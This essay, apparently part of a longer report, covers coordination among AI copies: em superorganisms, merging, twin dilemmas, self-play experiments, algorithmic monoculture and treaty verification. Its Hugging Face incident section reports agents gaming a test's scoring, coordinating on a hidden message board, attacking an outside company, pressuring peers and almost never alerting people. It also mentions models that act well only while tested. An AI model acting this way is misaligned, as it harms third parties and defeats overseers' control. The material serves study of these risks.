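Some ems might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a similar view, that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Other ems might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Owners would choose people with either attitude to scan and copy.

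In a competitive, unregulated market, a small advantage is enough for superorganisms to take over. Suppose free copying has pushed wages down to $2 an hour, the cost of running an em. If a member of a superorganism produces $2.20 of work in that hour, its owner can afford to bid the price of hardware up to $2.20, and ems that produce only $2 can no longer cover their running costs.

A government could forbid groups of copies that act as one, but Shulman expects economies of brain emulations (ems) to double in size every few weeks, so a country whose ban slowed its growth would soon fall far behind. If two economies started out equal and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. The slower country might drop its ban to keep up, or the faster one might impose its own values by force.

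Superorganisms would also find it easy to trust their own members. All the copies start from one saved state, so the owner can test some thoroughly to learn about the motives of the rest. Experience might change a copy's loyalties, but the owner can replace it before that happens. Shulman concludes that such copies could solve collective-action problems among themselves without any law to enforce their agreements.

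He thinks this could turn out very badly or very well for everyone else. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one loyal em, and could have enough copies to assign one to watch each resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal constitution, to stop anyone building weapons of mass destruction, or to make a dictatorship permanent.

Superorganisms might also keep agreements with each other. Two states that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Any inspector could raise the alarm independently, but the teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets. After each inspection, the operators would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that, unlike human inspectors, they forgot what they had seen. A state could then admit foreign inspectors to its most sensitive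 sites without giving away information that would help an attacker.

Shulman thinks that with enough such agreements, the superorganisms could together form a singleton, the single top-level authority that Bostrom proposed as a remedy for destructive competition. But competition might already have changed the ems' values by then, so he recommends choosing and shaping the first ems carefully.

### Hanson's reply

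Robin Hanson, whose work on the economics of ems Shulman used, disagreed with him in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that groups need shared values to coordinate or that they can get shared values without giving up much else.

Hanson's first piece of evidence is that smaller units tend to have more values in common than larger ones, both in nature and in human organisations. The parts of one animal's brain share aims more closely than the members of its species do, and a small team is usually more loyal than a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful at every scale, we would expect to see more of it in large groups. Hanson thinks it takes more effort in larger systems because their parts adapt to different circumstances and their values drift apart, so somebody has to detect and correct the drift.

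Shulman's method of replacing copies before they drift also has a drawback. A copy that spends a year on tax law learns things that a copy working on bridges does not, and there may be no easy way to combine the two minds afterwards. If the owner keeps going back to one saved version, most of that learning is lost. The version that does best on average may also be worse at every job than a specialist in that job. Hanson has a similar worry about selecting for loyalty. Human evolution and culture have already strongly shaped people to be loyal team members, so selecting further for loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

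Hanson also argues that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. Farmers who couldn't grow enough food on their land have long faced starvation, without belonging to a superorganism. An em could agree before its creation to receive certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer pay its costs. Even a very loyal group would need property rights to protect it from other groups, and it could then extend those rights to dealings among its own copies with little extra effort.

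The prisoner's dilemma supports part of this argument. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player values the other's points at a fraction *a* of its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better when *a* is above two thirds. If the other defects, cooperation is better when *a* is above one quarter. Players can therefore care somewhat less about each other than about themselves and still cooperate, so cooperation does not require a willingness to die for the group.

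Hanson concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger than they are now, but gives no reason to expect one that covers the world. He argues that shared values don't produce coordination by themselves (there is no "coordinate-by-values free lunch"), though he concedes that workers copied from the same trained em (brain emulation) will find it a little easier to coordinate.

His objection that owners of ems would have to find or create people who accept being deleted after an hour is weaker for language models, because AI companies routinely start a fresh copy of a model for a task and end it afterwards. His objection about lost learning still applies, because what a copy learns during a task is lost unless it leaves notes or the developer uses the record in later training. Companies can accept that loss as long as a fresh copy is good enough at most jobs.

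### Merging instead of bargaining

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a way for AI systems with quite different aims to become one party, and copies of one model at least start with something in common.

Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep checking that managers and staff serve the new company's interests instead of their own. Dai thinks two AI systems could avoid these ongoing checks by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their aims, checking its design once, and handing over everything they own to it.

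The argument assumes that each system has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system values it. Suppose two AI systems compete for 50 hectares of wet land and 50 of dry land. Each hectare of wet land is worth 2 to the first system and 1 to the second, while each hectare of dry land is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If they fight a war that either is equally likely to win and that ruins 40% of the land, the winner gets land worth 90 to it, so fighting is worth 45 to each on average. A merged system that gave equal weight to both sets of aims would use the wet land for the first system's purposes and the dry land for the second's, which is worth 100 to each. A treaty could divide the land in the same way, but both systems would have to keep guarding the border.

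Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might merge into a singleton by repeating this process. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might all adopt the same combined aims, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. This approach could stall when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left to check.

Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had compared humans in a world of very capable robots to retired people choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and so mostly want neighbours who obey the law and respect property. Dai objects that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protect people. He also thinks some safety measures might put an AI system at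 a disadvantage, because a system that people can shut down or give new aims at any time may be unable to merge with one that they can't control.

Critics reply that current AI systems have no explicit utility function to average, and that whatever aims they have are spread through billions of numbers that nobody knows how to separate into aims and abilities. On this view, the claim that two such systems could merge their utility functions is not much more informative than the same claim about two people. Dai presents merging only as one example of easy coordination, and two systems might instead build a successor together and train it towards a compromise. But they would then face the problem developers face now of making sure a new system has the aims they intended.

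A related objection is that a language model's code reveals very little about what it will do, so reading each other's code would give AI systems less reason to trust each other than people often assume. The critics compare reading a model's weights to looking at scans of another person's brain. Two systems could test each other in simulations, but a system that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

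Software may also be harder to punish than a person. Someone who breaks a contract has one body and usually an address, so they can't easily hide from a government for long. A program that can copy itself to computers in other countries could break an agreement and keep running elsewhere after the authorities shut down the original. This matters less for a model that needs a large data centre, because few places could host it.

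These replies make merging between today's systems look unlikely. They apply less to future systems designed to let others inspect their aims, and the gains from cooperation might be a reason to build such systems.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Copies of one model might cooperate even without merging or making an agreement. Suppose two reasoners play the prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms. If they start in the same state, receive the same instructions and reason in the same way, they will either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 each. A player that knows this seems to have a good reason to cooperate, even if it cares only about its own points.

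The usual argument for defection still seems valid too. Nothing the player does can change the twin's choice, and defecting earns more whichever choice the twin makes. Causal decision theory recommends defection because it counts only what a choice causes. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence of what the twin will do, so it recommends cooperation. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades without agreeing. Whether copies of a model cooperate therefore depends on how that model reasons, and knowing that they are copies is not enough to predict it.

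The argument for cooperation doesn't require perfect twins. Let *p* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so an evidential reasoner cooperates when

3p > 5 − 4p

which means that *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If two copies with the same instructions match 95% of the time, cooperating earns 2.85 points and defecting earns 1.2. If different instructions lower the match to 65%, cooperating earns 1.95 and defecting 2.4, so the reason to cooperate disappears.

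Different memories have a similar effect. A copy whose partners have cheated it for a week may choose differently from one that has just started. Two copies with identical instructions can also give different answers because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If both copies cooperate with the same probability *q*, each earns an average of 1 + 3*q* − *q*² points. This average rises from 2.25 when *q* is one half to 3 when *q* is 1, so a developer choosing one rule for all the copies would still make them always cooperate.

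The copies' owners can also have opposed interests. Suppose a landlord and a tenant use the same model to negotiate the rent. Any money the tenant saves is lost to the landlord, so the copies can't benefit both by reasoning alike. If two shops use the same model to set prices, the copies can benefit both shops by cooperating, but customers pay higher prices. An owner might therefore want copies to cooperate in one case and compete in another, and would write different instructions for each.

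Reasoning alike can be a disadvantage when copies need to do different things. If two identical copies both decide to fix the same file, they will interfere with each other, and if each leaves it to the other, the file won't get fixed. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as letting the copy with the lower serial number go first.

### What models do when they expect to face themselves

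Copies of a model often fail to cooperate in practice. In some of the simulated crises that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran, copies of one model escalated against each other. In the pricing experiments, copies kept prices high together, but the threat of retaliation can explain that even if the copies don't see themselves as one party.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested more directly whether a model behaves differently when it thinks its opponent is itself. In their game, each of two players receives 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player who contributes *C* points when the total is *T* earns

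(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

Each point in the pool returns only 0.8 points to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. Each player earns 10 points a round if neither contributes, and 16 if both contribute everything. But the twin argument implies that even selfish copies should contribute everything.

The experimenters paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. They told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told each model to value the common good, to maximise its own points, or just to follow the rules, and ran 100 games for every combination. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models were told they faced themselves.

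| Model | Both told to value the common good | Both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

In the second column of results, selfish players contributed more when they thought the opponent reasoned as they did. This fits the twin argument, though they still contributed less than it recommends. The first column doesn't fit, since players who valued the common good should have had no reason to hold back when playing themselves. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection by an equally capable opponent.

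The wording may also explain the differences. In this first study, the experimenters repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition. In one game it counted seven reminders and took them to mean that competition was being emphasized more and more. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking the models to explain themselves. The differences shrank to about half a point or less in the same two columns, and the selfish result reversed for Llama 4 and Qwen3.

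A third study used four real copies of the same model, all with the same instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to value the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more a round when they were told they were playing with copies of themselves. This information made no significant difference for GPT-4o, and copies of Llama 4 instructed to be selfish contributed less when they received it. When Llama 4's instructions gave only the rules, contributions fell towards zero by the end, with or without the information.

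That last result is good evidence that sharing weights isn't enough to make copies act as one party, because the players were copies with identical instructions. The study is less useful for estimating how often copies cooperate, because only 7 of its 12 comparisons were statistically significant, the points were worth nothing, and newer models may behave differently.

### The Hugging Face incident

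In July 2026, a very large number of AI agents cooperated without anyone telling them to during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can break into software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It started tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each meant to work alone.

Some agents had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models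 and datasets.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training begin leaving notes for each other |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents using a message board, but they let the test continue |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests set up the main message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
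| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and begins to contain it |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice anything suspicious, although Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by July 13. The agents organised themselves much faster. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted more than 1,000 messages.

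The attack was a by-product of the cheating. METR found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. They had already found answers that METR believes would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they got those answers.

### How far the agents behaved as one

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

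In some respects, the agents came close to Shulman's superorganism. They gave each other useful findings, though this did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agents holding back to free-ride on the others' work. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more budget left. The newcomer then became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

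Some agents also took part in experiments that risked ending their own run or failing their own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and apparently gave in after a peer said the result would help hundreds of others.

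These sacrifices are weaker evidence of unity than they may seem, because many of the volunteers had little to lose. Suppose an experiment ends an agent's run but raises the chance of success of 1,000 others by 0.1 percentage points each, a total gain of one expected success. A member of a superorganism should volunteer even if it has an 80% chance of passing its own task, since the group would still have a net gain of 0.2 expected successes. An agent that cares mainly about its own task should volunteer only if it expects to fail anyway.

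Both kinds of behaviour occurred. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, and one with plenty of budget left wrote that its own prospects might be close to zero. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment decided not to run a risky version itself because that might spoil its own result. But other agents did extra work that could help only their peers, and called it altruistic in their reasoning.

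Coordination also broke down at times. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding digital signatures to their messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A single mind wouldn't need signatures, but people in a human organisation need to know who gave an order even if they agree about everything.

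The copies did not all make the same moral judgements either. At least one declined to join the attack because it was malicious. Another asked on the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be manipulation. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a person, and none did.

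The incident shows that many copies of a model can organise a large project that nobody assigned. It is much weaker evidence of how they would settle a conflict of interest, because their interests barely conflicted. They were all trying to trick the same scoring system, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 as trying to help the group or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications closely.

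It is also unclear how much being copies contributed to the agents' cooperation. The agents often understood very short messages that would puzzle an outsider, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also cooperated, so identical weights were not required. Training is another possible cause. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings, and the internal model had gone through part of its training while an earlier message board was in use. Nobody has repeated the test with agents from several companies, or with copies whose instructions set them against each other.

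METR's evidence also has gaps. OpenAI selected transcripts mainly from agents that had used the message board, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate how many of the tens of thousands of other agents would have joined if they had found it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found errors in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them about agents like itself.

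### What unity does to a race

Developers in a race mostly use their own models, so copies of one model usually end up on the same side. Suppose two rivals each run 100,000 copies, and each loses 30% of the work to duplication, conflicts and checking. If better coordination cuts the loss to 10%, each side gets the work of 90,000 copies instead of 70,000. Both become 29% more productive, but they still have the same reasons to race, because better coordination among a side's own copies doesn't make it more willing to accept a rival's victory.

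Unity among copies can also remove the restraint that employees provide by being able to refuse an order, resign or tell the public. The few agents that objected in July did not stop the attack, and none of them looked for help outside the group. A developer or government staffed by loyal copies would have fewer people who could object, and a mistaken belief shared by the copies would be more likely to go unnoticed.

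Shulman gives an extreme example of how this could weaken deterrence. Suppose a surprise attack would completely destroy an enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own lives would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism might see the deaths as a temporary loss of staff. A superorganism with a million members that could double its numbers every month would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months. The threat of retaliation would therefore deter it much less than it would deter people, even if the enemy could respond instantly.

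The example assumes members that really don't mind dying and hardware that can be replaced quickly. Present systems don't clearly meet either condition, and recovering from a war that destroyed chip factories could take years. People still control the governments that would order such an attack, and those people would be among the dead.

Copies might do more to reconcile rivals if both sides used the same model. If two armies bought the same company's system, the copies might reason alike, or message each other, and decline to fight. This could prevent a war, but it would also mean that neither government controlled its own weapons. Both governments would therefore try to stop copies from cooperating with the other side's, by giving them hostile instructions, keeping them from communicating or training separate models. But each would still want the copies on its own side to work together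 as closely as possible.

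## Errors shared by many users of the same model

Copies of a model can also do harm together without communicating, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten banks each use a system that misses a serious risk in 5% of months. If the failures are independent, all ten systems fail in the same month about once every 10 trillion months (0.05¹⁰). If the banks use copies of one system that always fail together, all ten fail in one month out of 20.

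The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at half a failure a month, but with copies 95% of months pass without any failure, instead of 60%. Identical copies are therefore safer where a single failure ruins everything, as in a machine that stops if any part breaks, and more dangerous where people can cope with one failure but not with ten. If one bank is in trouble, the other nine can lend to its customers, but nobody can do this if all ten are in trouble.

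Each bank still gains by choosing the best system on offer. Suppose a bank's own system fails independently in 5% of months, a shared model fails in 4%, and each failure costs the bank $1 million. A bank that switches to the shared model saves $10,000 a month on average. Suppose also that a month in which all ten banks fail costs outsiders $1 billion. When the tenth bank joins the other nine, the expected cost to outsiders rises from $2 million a month to $40 million. This added cost is an externality, even though the bank meant no harm and now makes fewer mistakes.

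### How a better tool can make everyone worse off

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if no disaster happens.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other and equally accurate. Chance decides which firm hires first, and the other hires whoever it ranks highest among the remaining candidates.

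All the rankings contain errors. In one version, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order)

where a higher φ means greater accuracy. As an example, take three candidates who would bring a firm profits of 100, 0 and −100. If φ is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm, a firm puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. These are one firm's average profits:

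| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own ranking** | 24.1 | 23.0 |
| **Algorithm** | 27.2 | 23.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms choose the algorithm and earn 23.3 each instead of 24.1.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice and only breaks even on average. If both use their own rankings, the second firm can often hire its first choice, and it makes 5.4 on average. The firm that hires first gains only 3.7 from the algorithm's accuracy.

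Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two conditions are enough for this to happen at some level of algorithmic accuracy:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. A second opinion is then worth having.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

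Both conditions always hold for the kind of ranking in the example. They also hold with three candidates if the errors follow a normal distribution, but they can fail with other kinds of error or longer lists. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

The harmful range of accuracy can also be narrow. In the example, sharing the algorithm does harm only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm does better to keep its own ranking, and above it both firms gain from sharing. The loss in the example is 3.5%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar case with a loss of about 4%. They can also construct cases where a profit turns into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture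 there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The model is therefore better evidence that good individual choices can lead to a worse overall result than that the resulting loss is large.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Firms that buy models from different developers may still share errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using two sets of multiple-choice results. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models,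 even those from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

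The correlation *ρ* also shows how much a panel of judges is worth. If it has *k* members, its effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten identical copies have a correlation of 1, so they count as one vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 judges that checked product descriptions for online shops.

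| Panel | Members | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Judges of product descriptions (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models' errors overlapped heavily even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

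Accurate models can make fewer joint errors than weaker ones even when their errors are more correlated. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong in about 5% of cases. Two small open models that are each wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, are both wrong in about 16%. A firm that chose the weaker models for diversity would get more errors overall and more joint errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective votes, but a majority vote of the three most accurate models still performed best.

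Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models that are now old, for probabilities on 568 questions about real events from a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of such correlation comes from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters on the website had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though the test was too small to rule it out.

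Models can also be alike in one respect and different in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seem to be standardising the style of programs, while programmers' overall approaches to problems still vary. A shared habit, such as always using 42 as the starting number for a random number generator, is usually harmless, but a shared security flaw would let an attacker use one method against every program that contained it.

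### What central banks fear and what they have seen

Financial authorities worry that similar AI systems could turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond and each fund's sale lowers the price by 1 percentage point. If the funds' models sell after falls of 3%, 6%, 9% and so on, a 3% fall causes one sale and the price ends up down 4%. If all ten funds use a model that sells after a 3% fall, they all sell and the price ends up down 13%.

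In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed market correlation among four AI-related vulnerabilities, according to Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). Funcas also reports that the three largest outside providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models at British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. An April 2025 Bank of England report said that AI could cause correlated behaviour, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) instead highlights cyberattacks and high share prices as AI risks from the Bank's July 2026 report.

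In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a post on the International Monetary Fund's blog, Adrian (2026) asks supervisors to identify where firms depend on the same AI systems and where synchronised trading could make prices move together. An article on interest.co.nz points out that regulators could add to the problem by favouring a few approved AI providers. Each bank would then have a good reason to choose the same supplier as its rivals.

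*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank in May 2026, includes simulations by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that compare language models with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners from the pricing experiments. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws because everyone else does. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* links this partly to the programs' avoidance of choices that had turned out badly before. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. These results weaken the simplest version of the concern, that language models will all sell at once, but supervisors may find unpredictable traders no easier to manage.

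These are warnings and simulations, apart from the Flash Crash, a real event that involved much simpler programs. There is some evidence from real markets that generative AI makes traders behave more alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cryptocurrency trading by Cao and colleagues, which found that monoculture emerged as traders gained access to generative AI. That supports only part of the concern, because a crisis would also require traders to sell at the same time and find too few buyers.

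### People share errors too

People's errors also overlap a good deal, because professionals attend the same schools, read the same research and follow the same fashions. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. An algorithm that replaces ten managers therefore doesn't replace ten independent opinions. Still, people's errors overlap less than the models' do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where nine models are worth a little over two.

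Hedden and Raghavan also question the common fear that when firms share a hiring algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs. When 20 firms used a variety of language models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. But the number of jobs is the same either way, so the same number of people end up without a job.

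In the same simulations, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because highly ranked people received several offers and could choose. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere, but people it underrates can do little to improve their chances.

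Another reply is that one shared system can combine many opinions. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms made their best hires when they all used the average of every firm's independent estimates, rather than each relying on its own. But independent estimates are hard to get. Kohli's panel of nine models was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member, and on some tasks it was less accurate.

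### One repair for every copy

Shared errors can be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision depends on one algorithm than when the discrimination results from many interacting algorithms.

Suppose a medical model makes a particular dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, and each hospital sees 100 such cases a month. One hospital would see the error about once every eight years. If 1,000 hospitals use the same model and pool their reports, they would see it about ten times in the first month. The developer could then correct every copy with one update, whereas a thousand doctors with the same bad habit would each have to unlearn it.

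This is a large advantage for errors that are rare, visible and not too harmful the first time, but it depends on hospitals reporting their errors and installing the update. It helps little with an error that appears only in a crisis, because the first sign of trouble may be every copy failing. A bad update can also reach everybody at once, as Grok's did.

### When it helps to choose alike

Sometimes people need to make the same choice and it hardly matters which one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 language models and a group of people on open-ended tasks such as naming a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of one model matched 72% of the time and people 31% of the time. Two ambulance services that had lost contact might therefore find each other more easily if both asked the same model where to meet.

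When the experimenters instead rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. This failure to differ matters on a crowded road or in a falling market. If a motorway closes and every driver asks the same model for a detour, the side road it recommends may soon be blocked too. Using different models reduced the matching, and so did telling a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random. The second method costs far less than developing another model.

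## Whether people can agree on limits in time

Ten boat owners who share a lake could save the fish by agreeing on a quota. They would have to bargain over how much each may catch, check that nobody takes more, and punish a cheat before the extra fish outweigh the punishment. AI developers who wanted to slow a race would also have to agree on limits, check for violations, and punish them in time. These steps are slow, and the faster research goes, the more a cheat gains before the others can respond.

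### Six months of cheating

Suppose two developers agree to stop improving their models, and inspectors visit each of them once a year. If the inspectors never miss a violation and cheating is equally likely to start on any day, they discover a violation six months after it starts, on average. In that time the cheat gains six months of progress at the old pace of research, or the equivalent of five years if AI has made research ten times faster.

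At the faster pace, the inspectors would have to visit every five weeks to limit the cheater to six months of progress, because they would then discover the violation after about 18 days on average.

Talks and penalties take time too. The next table uses invented durations to show how much progress a developer could make during each stage, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the old pace.

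| Stage | Time it takes | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms | 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| Discovering a violation | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Deciding on a penalty and applying it | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |

METR found that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as it did a year earlier, so the column for twice the old pace may already apply to that company. Nobody has measured a tenfold speedup.

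Long talks can also leave the terms out of date. Suppose the parties want to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third each year. After two years, a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the talks began. If algorithms improve twice as fast, the factor is 81. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a limit that tightens every few months, or one that depends on how models perform in tests.

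A penalty deters a developer only if the developer would lose more from it than it has gained by cheating before the penalty arrives. Suppose a developer that cheats gains 10 from each month's worth of extra progress, measured at the old pace, and loses 100 from the penalty. With the durations in the table, the penalty arrives nine months after the violation begins. By then the developer has gained 90 at the old pace, which is less than the penalty, but 180 at twice the pace, which is more. A penalty of 1,000 would be enough even at ten times the pace, but a developer with seven and a half years' worth of extra progress might be powerful enough to ignore it.

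The parties could save most of the last three months by agreeing on the penalty in advance. For example, chip makers could suspend deliveries to a developer as soon as inspectors report a violation, much as the Chicago exchange paused trading without holding a meeting. The danger is that a false report would also trigger the penalty. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks from AI agents that can bind themselves, and a treaty carries the same risks if nobody can stop its penalties once they start. Suspending deliveries is fairly safe because the supplier can resume them.

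Speed matters less if the agreement limits something that is slow to build. A developer that needs a new data centre to cheat has to put up a large building and connect it to the power grid, so inspectors have time to notice. But they can't see from outside when a developer improves its algorithms in an existing data centre. As AI speeds up research, limits on chips should therefore hold up better than limits on research, although they don't cover the better algorithms that also improve models.

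### When bargaining is cheap

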